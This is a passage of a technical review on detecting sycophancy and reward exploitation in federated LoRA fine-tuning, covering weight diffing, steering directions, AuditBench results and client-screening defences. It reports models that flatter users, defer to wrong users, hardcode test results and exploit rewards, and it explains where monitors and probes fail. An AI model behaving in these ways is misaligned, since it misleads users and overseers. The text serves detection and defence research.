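3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the sycophantic answers, which gives θ₊, and another copy on the opposite answers, which gives θ₋.
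4. Subtract one from the other: w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Both copies start from θ₀, so w also equals (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀). Anything both copies learned equally, such as the answer format, cancels out.

Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights should make it more sycophantic, and subtracting one should make it less so. To test an unknown update τ, the operator computes its cosine similarity with w:

cos(τ, w) = ⟨τ, w⟩ / (‖τ‖ ‖w‖)

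Here ⟨τ, w⟩, the inner product, is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Suppose an update has only two entries, one for the chat format and one for agreeing with users. The sycophantic copy's update is (3, 1) and the opposite copy's is (3, −1), so their difference w is (0, 2). An unknown update of (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with w, while a harmless, format-only update of (3, 0) has a similarity of 0. Comparing the harmless update with the sycophantic copy's update alone would give 0.95, because both updates include the format change.

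Real updates have far more entries, and two random matrices of that size are almost at right angles. For 4096 by 4096 matrices, the typical cosine similarity is about 1/4096, or 0.0002, so even 0.01 might be meaningful. But updates to the same base model are usually more alike than random matrices, so the operator needs to know what values harmless updates produce.

With LoRA adapters, the operator should compare the products BA rather than the separate factors. The inner product ⟨BA, B′A′⟩ can be computed without building the large matrices, because it equals the sum of the diagonal entries of (BᵀB′)(A′Aᵀ), which is a 16 by 16 matrix at rank 16. Under exact averaging, the aggregated update's inner product with w is the mean of the clients' inner products, so a client that trained against sycophancy can cancel out one that trained towards it.

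### Evidence from steering and monitoring

The experimenters compared weight steering with activation steering, as in the ADL experiments. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that differed considerably from the training questions. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not only its tone.

One experiment used questions about greatest common divisors in which the user suggested an answer. The suggestion was always right in training, so a model could do well by copying it, but it was always wrong in the test. Weight steering was again better at undoing the effects of this training. Something similar could plausibly happen in federated learning, where a client whose users are usually right might train the shared model to agree with them even when they are wrong.

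The evidence for detection is more preliminary and concerns a different trait, emergent misalignment, which is the wider misbehaviour that the bad-advice models also learned. The experimenters built an "evil" direction and measured its cosine similarity with updates from harmful and control datasets. With a few exceptions, the similarity showed which updates came from the harmful data. The experimenters did not need to find a prompt that made a model misbehave, which would be a major advantage for a server without client data.

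The experimenters built some of these directions from the harmful datasets themselves and others from answers to personality questions. The second kind better fits the situation of an operator who doesn't know what the clients trained on. The experimenters also caution that a single, possibly unreliable number is hard to act on. The steering results show that a sycophancy direction can change behaviour, but not that it can identify an unknown update, so a test with sycophantic updates would be a natural next step.

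### Persona vectors

A persona vector is the equivalent direction in activation space. The experimenter collects activations from answers that show a trait and from answers that show its opposite, and subtracts the means:

v = mean(a with the trait) − mean(a with the opposite)

The operator can then run probe inputs through both models and measure how far the activation difference points along v. This takes less compute than contrastive weight steering because it needs no fine-tuning, but it works only if the probe inputs bring out the change.

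Directions of this kind can separate sycophantic answers from others very well within one model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested them on Qwen3-30B with simple arithmetic problems. In the middle layers, the directions separated agreement with wrong claims from agreement with correct ones with an AUC above 0.97. The questions were controlled and the model demonstrably knew the answers, so an operator would probably get a lower AUC on ordinary conversations.

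Sheshadri and colleagues had less success when they used persona vectors to make AuditBench models reveal their hidden behaviours. They built vectors for four personas (pirate, cartoonishly evil, Shakespearean and paranoid), each from 50 pairs of prompts, and all four did worse than vectors for honesty or confessing. Even the honesty vector lowered the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have. However, none of the personas was sycophantic, and making a model confess is a different task from measuring how an update changed it.

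### Behaviour-level results from AuditBench

Five of the 14 AuditBench behaviours are close to sycophancy or reward exploitation. The investigator examined each behaviour's four Llama models 16 times with each tool.

| Behaviour | What the model does | How well investigators found it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Always flatters the user in a plausible way | Reliably, by ordinary questioning |
| Defer to users | Agrees with users who are wrong, even about serious errors | In 17 of 64 runs by questioning, and in 41 of 64 with summaries of longer automated conversations |
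| Contextual optimism | Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Rarely by questioning; in 15 and 14 of 16 runs on two models with a tool that makes the model write user messages |
| Hardcode test cases | Writes in the expected test results for impossible problems and presents this as a complete solution | A sparse autoencoder found related features, but investigators did not identify the behaviour from them |
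| Reward wireheading | Writes reward functions that an AI system could cheat | Poorly, by rank-1 truncation |

Flattery appears in ordinary answers, so an operator should be able to find it without examining the weights. Deference was easier to find in longer conversations, where the user has time to make a mistake and insist on it. A single-turn sycophancy test could therefore miss deference.

For the model that hardcodes test results, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. In response, the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check for hardcoded results. The feature identified the subject but not what the model did wrong. An operator who already suspects reward exploitation could use the same clue more effectively.

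Investigators also mistook one model's growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation for sycophancy, even though the summaries for that model described the behaviour accurately.

Some detection failures may come from the models being tested. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models, including those trained to flatter or defer, with an untrained Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Only seven passed. If a detection method finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour is weak.

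The two reward-related behaviours are also imperfect substitutes for a model that exploits its own reward, because both came from supervised training on demonstrations or descriptions, and the wireheading model writes flawed reward functions for other systems.

### Models trained on a reward they can cheat

*Countdown-Code* (2026), which comes closer to the real problem, measured how often models exploited tests before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The final measurements used HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training environment. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's exploitation rate rose from 4% in the base model to 41% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning.

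A model that shows almost no reward exploitation at one stage of training can therefore exploit its reward at the next. A server that diffs the model only after the first few rounds may find little, so it should repeat the test as training continues.

Other studies look for a model's understanding of its reward before the cheating becomes obvious. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scores whether a model can judge if its solution does the intended task, predict what the test will accept, and identify a way to exploit the gap between them. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 0.10 and cheated 8% of the time. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.60 to 0.65 and cheated 45% to 50% of the time. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but cheated 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. A model with a high score seems able to exploit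 its reward, but the score does not predict how often it will.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tunes models on synthetic documents that give them contrasting beliefs, then measures how strongly their behaviour favours the grader. This preference increased substantially in two models trained to exploit rewards, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits those models had learned, so the measure may detect a general tendency to please the grader. A server could run this test on the shared model without client data, but results from two models are little evidence of how often it would give false alarms.

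The reward model's activations can also provide evidence of exploitation. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that, among high-scoring answers, the scores often failed to separate genuine answers from exploitative ones, but a direction in the activations separated them clearly. The comparison included 32 genuine and 74 exploitative answers for sycophancy, but only 2 genuine and 303 exploitative ones for cheating on code, so the result for code is much less certain. In systems such as FedRLHF, where clients keep their reward functions private, each client would have to run this check itself.

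### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Researchers developed most of the diffing methods on models from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning can change the weights quite differently.

The clearest difference is sparsity, the share of weights that stay unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights across ten language models. Yet the changes to almost every matrix were nearly full-rank. A sparse matrix can still have high rank. For example, the identity matrix is zero everywhere except on the diagonal, but all its singular values are equal.

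In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured less extreme sparsity. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Part of the effect comes from bfloat16, a low-precision number format. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough to make such small changes visible, most of the sparsity disappeared.

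The measured sparsity also depends on what counts as a change. Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reinforcement-learning model, were unchanged, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% for the same model. *Sparsity Curse* also lists a supervised model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement-learning model with 46.5%, so sparsity alone cannot show how a client trained its adapter.

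If the server adds the LoRA update BA to base weights stored in bfloat16, as FLoRA might after each round, rounding could erase many of the small changes in BA. The server can still calculate those changes if it keeps the adapter separate, so the operator should save the adapter before merging it. This follows from the number format, but none of these studies tested it on federated adapters.

Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing the weights most important to the base matrix's largest singular directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning targets them. Because these are directions of the original weights, the finding alone does not show whether a few directions dominate the weight difference.

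Separate reinforcement-learning runs tend to change the same weights. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the overlap between the positions changed in different runs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance, on a scale where 1 means the positions were identical. But Wu and colleagues found that the updates from pairs of such runs were almost at right angles, even when both runs trained on mathematics. These findings are compatible because two updates can change the same weights and still be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are.

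This is a problem for contrastive weight steering. If two models can learn mathematics through nearly unrelated updates, two clients might also learn to exploit a test through unrelated updates. A reference direction from one client could then have almost no similarity to the other's update. Directions from supervised fine-tuning might do even worse.

Averaging such updates can also damage the model. When Wu and colleagues merged two 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, the merged model's accuracy on school mathematics fell below the average of the originals, although merging two supervised models raised accuracy. Federated clients return to a shared model every round, so their updates may stay closer together than those of independently trained models.

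### Why the largest direction may not be enough

Rank-1 truncation relies on a low stable rank. But in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that weight differences after reinforcement learning had one large singular value followed by a long tail of smaller ones, and that the tail accounted for nearly all of the squared Frobenius norm.

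The largest piece can still matter a great deal. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tests this by keeping only that piece and scaling it up to the size of the full update. It reports that the resulting models reason almost as well as the originals. The scaling factor is the square root of the stable rank, so it is about 1.4 at a stable rank of 2 and 10 at a stable rank of 100. Ordinary truncation omits this scaling, so the truncated model might show little of what it learned through reinforcement learning.

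Ye and colleagues also removed the smaller pieces during training, replacing the accumulated update with its rank-1 part every ten steps. The models earned lower rewards on the training problems but did almost as well on new ones. The smaller pieces evidently helped the models earn rewards on the training problems without improving the intended skill much.

Ye and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Overfitting differs from exploiting a flawed test, but both raise the reward more than the intended skill. If exploitation is also in the smaller pieces, an operator who keeps only the largest piece would see the legitimate improvement and miss the cheating.

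Safety behaviour may depend on the smaller pieces too. Ye and colleagues reduced four finished reinforcement-learning models to their enlarged rank-1 pieces, and each model's score on a safety benchmark fell by about four points. A fifth model, whose training had included supervised stages, improved from 45 to 66. Enlarging one piece might itself lower the score somewhat, so the drops do not prove that the discarded pieces contained the safety behaviour.

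An operator who suspects that reinforcement learning was used should therefore keep all the pieces of an adapter where possible, and test the largest one at both its original and enlarged strength. This matters most for the stacked updates in FLoRA, which could have a much longer tail than a single adapter.

Ye and colleagues also compared rank-1 LoRA training with the main direction found by training all the weights on the same data. The overall cosine similarity was close to zero, but the output directions matched better than the input directions. Reference adapters should therefore be trained with the same method the clients use, and comparing output directions separately may help.

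### Agreement in general and agreement with a wrong user

The operator wants to detect a conditional policy, such as agreeing when the user is wrong. A direction labelled "sycophancy" but built from examples of agreement might instead represent agreement in general, a warm tone or the subject of the questions.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct for sycophancy by presenting both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. The model agreed that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which suggests sycophancy. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually rejected the reverse, which looks like a stable preference. If the test had presented only one side, the two cases would have looked the same.

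Buchan then subtracted the average activations before agreement from those before disagreement, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations. This reduced agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on correct factual statements, although the model had agreed with both about equally often before steering. The direction mainly affected sycophantic agreement, but it also made the model less likely to confirm facts, such as that the Earth is round.

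Vennemeyer and colleagues obtained much cleaner directions. The directions for agreeing with correct and incorrect claims had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 early in the network, which fell to 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for excessive praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout the network. Adding any one of these directions mainly changed the matching behaviour.

The two studies probably got different results because of how and where they built their directions. Buchan compared agreement with disagreement and steered at layer 8, where the model may not yet separate the two kinds of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled whether the user was right as well as whether the model agreed, and found selective effects from around layer 20.

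The same choice matters for weight directions. Suppose the two entries of an update now stand for agreeing with users who are right and agreeing with users who are wrong. A sycophantic copy learns (1, 1), and an opposite copy that always disagrees learns (−1, −1), so their difference is w = (2, 2). A harmless update that makes the model more likely to confirm correct statements, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with w. If the opposite copy instead confirms correct statements and corrects wrong ones, it learns (1, −1). Then w = (0, 2), and the harmless update has a similarity of zero.

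*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same sycophancy score may agree with wrong users for different reasons, one to seek approval and the other to avoid conflict, and that the two may need different remedies. A single reference direction may therefore miss some kinds of sycophancy.

### Control adapters

An operator could distinguish between these possibilities with control adapters, which share some features of the suspected fault but not the fault itself. The following set is a proposal based on the studies above.

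| Suspected fault | Control adapter | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with users who are right and corrects those who are wrong | Agreement in general |
| Sycophancy | Gives wrong answers when the user has stated no opinion | Inaccuracy without deference |
| Sycophancy | Praises the user but answers accurately | A flattering tone |
| Reward exploitation | Solves the same programming tasks properly, with the tests visible | The subject and format of the tasks |
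| Reward exploitation | Writes fixed outputs when the user asks for them | Hardcoding as a coding style |
| Reward exploitation | States that an impossible task is impossible | Exposure to impossible tasks |
| Reward exploitation | Learns the same tasks by reinforcement learning with a sound reward | The effects of reinforcement learning itself |

All the adapters should start from the same model and be trained on similar amounts of data. The operator should train several of each kind with different random seeds, since one run might produce an unusual direction. The first test is whether new adapters with the fault have a higher cosine similarity to the reference direction than the controls. If they don't, the direction isn't useful for judging an unknown update.

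The operator also needs to know how much faulty training must be present for the test to detect it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained an activation monitor only on adapters whose training data contained either no reward exploitation or nothing but reward exploitation. It then tested the monitor on adapters in which such data made up 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the training set. The operator could use the same series of mixtures to find the proportion at which a weight direction stops working. Mixing data within one adapter is different from averaging adapters, so the operator should repeat the test on simulated aggregates.

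If an update passes these comparisons and still looks suspicious, the operator can test the model's behaviour directly. To test for sycophancy, the operator should present the model with both sides of the same question, including over several turns. To test for reward exploitation, the operator should give it tasks with some tests visible and others hidden. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may be an honest mistake, so the operator still has to read the code for signs of exploitation, such as hardcoded results.

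## Safe-FedLLM and the dilution of a minority of clients

All these tests become harder when only a few clients have the fault, because averaging shrinks those clients' contribution. The dilution is easy to calculate for the weights, but its effect on the model's behaviour is much harder to predict.

### Dilution under exact averaging

Suppose ten clients have equal weight and each returns an update with a single piece of strength 1. Nine clients learn the same piece, and the tenth learns a piece whose input and output directions are at right angles to theirs. The exact average contains the shared piece at strength 0.9 and the tenth client's piece at strength 0.1. Truncating this average to rank 1 removes the tenth client's piece but keeps 98.8% of the squared size, so the truncation would look almost lossless.

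| Clients | What the other clients learn | Strength of their strongest piece | Strength of the lone client's piece | Lone client's share of the squared size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The same piece | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 50 | The same piece | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04% |
| 50 | Unrelated pieces | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |

In the last row, the lone client's piece is as strong as any other, so singular value decomposition may return mixtures of these pieces. If the lone client had trained for longer and returned an update of strength 2, its piece would have strength 0.04 and rank first. Against nine clients with a shared piece, its update would need a strength above 9 to rank first.

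Repeated rounds counteract dilution. Suppose the tenth client trains in every round until its piece has strength 1 in its own model, and the other nine leave that piece unchanged. Each round then closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after T rounds the piece has strength 1 − 0.9ᵀ in the shared model. This is 0.1 after one round, 0.65 after ten and 0.90 after 22. With one such client in fifty, the strength would reach 0.87 after 100 rounds.

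If the other clients' training removes a tenth of the piece in each round, its strength levels off at 0.53, and if the training removes all of it, the strength never exceeds 0.1. An operator looking for a persistent minority should compare the shared model with the original base. Even when the other clients leave the piece alone, a single round adds only about 0.01 to it by round 22, while the accumulated difference from the base contains nearly all of it.

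### Behaviour does not shrink in proportion

*Safe-FedLLM* measured how much a minority of harmful clients changes the shared model. The experiment had ten clients with 500 examples each and ran for 100 rounds. The harmless clients trained on conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a public chat log, and the harmful clients trained on unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The experimenters then scored the safety of the shared model's answers to harmful requests and tested its general helpfulness.

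- Rule looks for fixed text patterns that indicate an unsafe answer.
- MD-Judge is a language model that reads each request together with the answer and decides whether the answer is safe. It can catch harmful answers that contain none of the patterns.
- MT-1 grades the first answer in each conversation of MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

Higher scores are better on all three. (A fourth measure, a reward model trained on human preferences, gave similar results.)

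| Harmful clients | Llama 3.1 8B, Rule | Llama 3.1 8B, MD-Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, MT-1 | Qwen2.5-7B, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.77 | 75.77 | 2.72 | 96.15 |
| 20% | 60.77 | 20.77 | 3.18 | 66.92 |
| 30% | 51.73 | 14.81 | 3.18 | 44.23 |
| 40% | 43.27 | 7.31 | 3.28 | 39.81 |
| 50% | 45.77 | 7.69 | 3.34 | 24.42 |

For Llama, two harmful clients out of ten lowered the MD-Judge score by 81% as much as five did. For Qwen the figure was 41%, close to the 40% expected if the drop were proportional to the number of harmful clients, so the steep early drop is not universal. Llama's helpfulness score rose slightly as its safety collapsed, so an operator who monitored only general quality would have seen no problem.

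Client sampling explains part of the damage. The server drew three of the ten clients in each round, so a harmful client had a third of the weight in the rounds it joined, though it averaged a tenth over all rounds. With two harmful clients in the pool, 47% of rounds included neither, 47% included one and 7% included both. The harmful updates also recurred over 100 rounds.

Thresholds could explain more of it. A model's decision to refuse a request depends on which kind of answer scores higher, so a small change in the scores can reverse it. The same dilution can therefore leave a behaviour almost intact or nearly remove it. Suppose the probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin in favour of refusal. A margin of 2 gives 88%. If a client's full update lowers the margin by 15, a fifth of that update lowers it by 3, and the probability falls to 27%. If the full update lowers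 the margin by only 5, a fifth of it leaves the probability at 73%.

A merging experiment shows both outcomes in one model. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse harmful requests and another to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm. The two updates were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.011). Averaging the copies equally halves both updates, so if the effect were proportional, each score would fall halfway between those of the original model and the copy fine-tuned for that task.

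| | Original model | Specialist | Halfway | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 28.7% | 88.0% | 58% | 81.1% |
| Names the right level of harm | 0.3% | 77.0% | 39% | 12.7% |

The refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer, partly because it came from 29 times as much data. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both copies 9,000 examples, the averaged model refused 58.8% of harmful requests, close to the new halfway point of 53%. But it still classified only 10.5% of the prompts correctly, so the difference in size doesn't fully explain the result. Classification needs a specific answer in a specific format, which a model that has learned to refuse may never give.

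Among the faults that concern an operator here, agreeing with the user is a broad tendency, like refusing, and might survive averaging better than a fault that needs several precise steps, such as recognising a flawed test and writing code to pass it. This is a guess from two behaviours in one small model. *AlignMerge* (2025) also cites earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues in which one misaligned model dominated the safety behaviour of a merged model, whose task scores hardly changed.

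### How Safe-FedLLM recognises a harmful update

*Safe-FedLLM* deals with the minority before averaging. Its classifier, the LoRA-Probe, works in four steps:

1. Take the B matrices of all the adapters in the model's first layer and subtract their values at the start of local training.
2. Flatten the differences into one long vector x, and divide it by its length to get x̃.
3. Compute s = σ(a·x̃ + c), where the vector a and the number c come from training and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.
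4. Classify the update as harmful if s is at least 0.8.

Step 2 removes the size of the update, so the probe classifies it only by direction and cannot use the norm-based statistics that some backdoor detectors use.

Three versions of the defence turn these scores into a weight for each client:

- Step-Level scores the adapter after each of the ten local training steps. A client's weight is the share of its steps that looked harmless, with older rounds counting for less.
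- Client-Level scores only the finished update and averages the resulting weights over the rounds in which the client took part.
- Shadow-Level has each client train a second adapter, used only for detection. If the probe flags a share ρ of its steps, the client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, so flagging half the steps cuts the weight to less than 1%.

The server multiplies these weights by the size of each client's dataset and skips the round if their average is below 0.2.

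The experimenters compared the defence with seven robust aggregation methods, which try to limit the influence of unusual updates without labelled examples. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, Trimmed Mean drops the most extreme values of each parameter, and DnC uses singular value decomposition to find outliers. With 30% harmful clients, the results on the same two datasets were:

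| Method | Llama, Rule | Llama, MD-Judge | Qwen, Rule | Qwen, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 51.73 | 14.81 | 60.77 | 44.23 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19 | 20.58 | 72.88 | 59.04 |
| Trimmed Mean | 51.54 | 11.35 | 60.38 | 43.46 |
| DnC | 60.00 | 16.92 | 80.58 | 67.12 |
| Step-Level | 88.85 | 76.35 | 70.38 | 58.46 |
| Client-Level | 84.42 | 65.96 | 69.04 | 56.73 |
| Shadow-Level | 91.92 | 77.12 | 97.88 | 96.92 |

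Shadow-Level brought both models back to about the scores they had without harmful clients. The other two versions worked well on Llama, but on Qwen they did worse than DnC. With the other three pairs of datasets, they beat all the robust methods on Qwen too. Sampling so few clients per round probably put the robust methods at a disadvantage. When three of the ten clients are harmful and each round samples three, harmful clients are the majority in 18% of rounds, and a method that favors the majority will then discard the honest update.

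On Llama, Client-Level flagged every harmful update, along with 2.5% to 17% of the harmless ones. These rates are consistent with only 60 updates per setting, three from each of the first 20 rounds, which would make them less certain. Flagging does not exclude a client. Even at a score of 1, the Client-Level formula leaves the client with 13% of its normal weight. In a round with two harmless clients, its share falls from 33% to about 6%, so this version deliberately dilutes harmful clients further but leaves them some influence.

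The defence has several requirements that an operator may be unable to meet:

- It needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless updates. The experimenters produced these by simulating clients with data from the same public datasets as in the test, though with different examples. The probe may partly have learned to recognise the datasets, and nobody has tested it on sycophantic clients.
- It needs every client's update, which secure aggregation hides.
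- Step-Level and Shadow-Level need help from the clients, since the probe scores each local step and a normal upload contains only the finished adapter. Shadow-Level also relies on clients to train the second adapter honestly on the same data, and it doubled the memory use from 21 to 41 GB.
- The clients must start from the same initial adapter values as the probe's training examples, and each base model needs its own probe.

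The probe also becomes less precise as the shared model changes. Step-Level and Client-Level therefore fix each client's weight after round 20, and a client whose training goes wrong after that keeps its good rating. Reward exploitation can appear late in training, so the defence could easily miss it.

### Why an earlier study could not tell the clients apart

An earlier study seems to contradict these detection rates. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) used a very similar setup with Llama 2 7B, in which three of ten clients trained on harmful answers. They concluded that the server could hardly distinguish harmful from harmless clients by their models. In one test, each of five pairs of clients trained on a different dataset, and two of the datasets were harmful. At round 100, the cosine similarities between the clients'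 updates showed no clusters, and the robust method Krum gave zero weight to two harmless clients.

Ye, Chai and colleagues also tried six robust aggregation methods and report safety gains of at most 4 points. Their tables include larger gains, up to 5.8 points on MD-Judge and 15 points on Rule, but none of the methods came close to restoring the model's safety. *Safe-FedLLM* later reported similar results for robust methods on Llama 3.1, so the two studies agree that harmful updates are not obvious outliers. Ye, Chai and colleagues' explanation is that both groups of clients train the model to answer directly and in detail, and differ only in the requests they answer.

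The studies differ in what they gave the detector. A similarity score weighs every difference between two updates equally, whereas a trained probe can concentrate on one direction. Suppose all updates have length 1, and their component along some direction is 0.1 if they are harmful and −0.1 if they are harmless. This raises the cosine similarity within each group by 0.01 and lowers it between the groups by 0.01. Differences in topic or language would easily hide a gap of 0.02. But a probe that has learned the direction could separate the groups perfectly, as long as the components vary by much less than 0.1 within each group.

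Timing may matter too, since the similarity test used round 100, while the probe was trained on the first ten rounds and the two simpler defences stop updating after round 20. The base models and adapter ranks also differed. Training a probe on the updates from the 2024 study would show whether labels alone explain the disagreement. The plot in *Safe-FedLLM*, where the two groups look clearly separate, is weaker evidence than the detection rates because the plotting method uses the labels to choose the projection.

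*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later method, tries to work without labels. It looks only at the normalisation layers, which rescale the activations between a model's main components. The server compares each client's changes in these layers with the median of the latest changes from all the clients it has seen. It then decides statistically whether the round contains one group of clients or two, and if there are two, it keeps the one closer to the median. The resulting models predicted text better than those from six other defences when 40% of 200 clients trained on wrong target words.

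This method still needs each client's update, and an ordinary LoRA adapter does not change the normalisation layers. Wrong target words are also a cruder fault than fluent but sycophantic answers. An honest group with unusual data, such as the only hospitals among many retailers, might form the second group and be excluded from the average.

Ye, Chai and colleagues repair the shared model after the last round, so the server doesn't need to identify the harmful clients. The server fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of safe responses to harmful requests and ordinary helpful answers. When another language model wrote these examples, the MD-Judge score rose from 26 to 84, compared with 66 for a federation without harmful clients. A similar repair might work for sycophancy if the operator knows to look for it. A diff of the repaired model would mix the clients' changes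 with the server's, so the operator should save a copy before the repair.

### Whether averaging erases a behaviour or hides it

A minority's behaviour may remain in the shared model's weights even when the model no longer shows it. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested this in *Fuse to Forget* by averaging six copies of the language model BERT, each trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Each copy had also learned its own shortcut, such as choosing the label according to which of two special tokens appeared in the text. The averaged model followed the shortcuts about as often as chance would predict, and it judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual copies did.

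In a second experiment, Zaman and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-2 on overlapping sets of news articles until the copies had memorised them, then averaged the copies and measured how much memorisation remained. Their memorisation score is 1 for the original GPT-2, and lower values mean stronger memorisation.

| Model | Articles that only one copy saw | Articles that all three copies saw |
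|---|---|---|
| A copy trained on the articles | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three copies | about 0.66 | 0.24 |

The average had lost much of what one copy alone had learned, but its score was still well below 1. It retained the common articles almost perfectly. The models in this study trained separately and merged once, so no client could influence the merged model repeatedly. That may be why the shortcuts disappeared at a weight of one sixth, while harmful training at 20% had a large effect over 100 federated rounds.

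The image classifiers in *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* did go through repeated rounds. The new linear classifier trained on the shared model's features reached 64.7%, compared with 43.1% for the model itself. The same kind of classifier reached 68.5% on a model whose clients had evenly mixed data, so uneven data lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 3.8 points. Retraining only the shared model's final layer on 200 images raised the model's accuracy to 53.3%. The damage was therefore largely, but not entirely, in how the model used its features.

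These results suggest that a little further training can bring back an ability the shared model seemed to have lost. They do not prove that one client's contribution survived, because features that other clients learned from dogs and horses may also help a new classifier recognise cats. If language models can also regain abilities they seemed to have lost, a diluted fault could return when someone fine-tunes the released model, even if the model passed every behavioural test before release.

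Structure that survives merging can also be useless. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads (parallel units within each attention layer) that the classification model relied on, and found that 49% to 65% of them still mattered in the merged models. But none of the four merged models classified more than 12.9% of the prompts correctly. So an operator who finds traces of a client's training in the weights must still show that those traces can affect the model's answers.

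Under exact averaging, a client's piece disappears only if other clients' pieces cancel it. If it is just small, an operator could in principle remove the stronger pieces and scale up the rest. In the first example, removing the shared piece and multiplying the rest by ten would recover the lone client's update exactly. With real updates, the rest would contain many clients' pieces, and scaling them all up could break the model before the operator learned anything.

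Averages of very different clients' updates can also be erratic. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN*, built a small example with three imaginary islands, each dominated by a different species of bird. Clients on the islands trained rank-2 adapters for a classifier with nine weights, and the server combined them exactly, as in FLoRA. The species were easy to tell apart by size, but the shared model's accuracy swung between more than 80% and less than 60% from round to round. Although the example was designed to go badly, it is a reason to diff several rounds, since any one may be unrepresentative.

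### A fault that many clients share

Averaging offers no protection when most clients teach the model the same thing. Ye, Chai and colleagues repeated their experiment with 50 and 100 clients, keeping the harmful share at 30%, and the MD-Judge score fell from about 55 to 11 and 9, respectively. The damage depended on the share of harmful clients, and a larger federation gave no protection.

The contrast also affects what a server can detect from the average alone. If the server skips the normalisation in step 2, the probe's raw score a·x for an exact average is the mean of the clients' raw scores. Suppose harmless clients score −1 on average and harmful clients score 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group.

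| Clients | Harmful clients | Shift in the average score | Normal variation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

One harmful client among ten shifts the score by about three times its normal variation, but one among a hundred shifts it by no more than its normal variation. Twenty harmful clients among a hundred shift it 20 times as much as one does. A larger federation therefore makes a single harmful client harder to detect, but a fixed share of harmful clients easier to detect. The calculation assumes that clients vary independently and that the server knows the normal score. Nobody has tried the probe on an aggregated update.

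Screening that compares clients with each other fails when the fault is common, because the majority sets the standard. If seven clients in ten were sycophantic, FedLNS or Multi-Krum might discard the three accurate ones. A probe trained on labelled examples avoids this weakness. With half the clients harmful, Shadow-Level kept Llama's MD-Judge score at 75 on BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat, although the score fell well below its normal level with some other datasets. But if nearly every client were faulty, the average weight would often fall below 0.2 and the server would skip those rounds. The operator would then have to correct the clients' data or rewards before training could continue.

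## What secure aggregation and differential privacy hide from the server

Many federated systems prevent the server from screening individual clients' updates, because an update can reveal some of the data that produced it. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy adds noise, so even the sum reveals little about any one client.

### Masks that cancel

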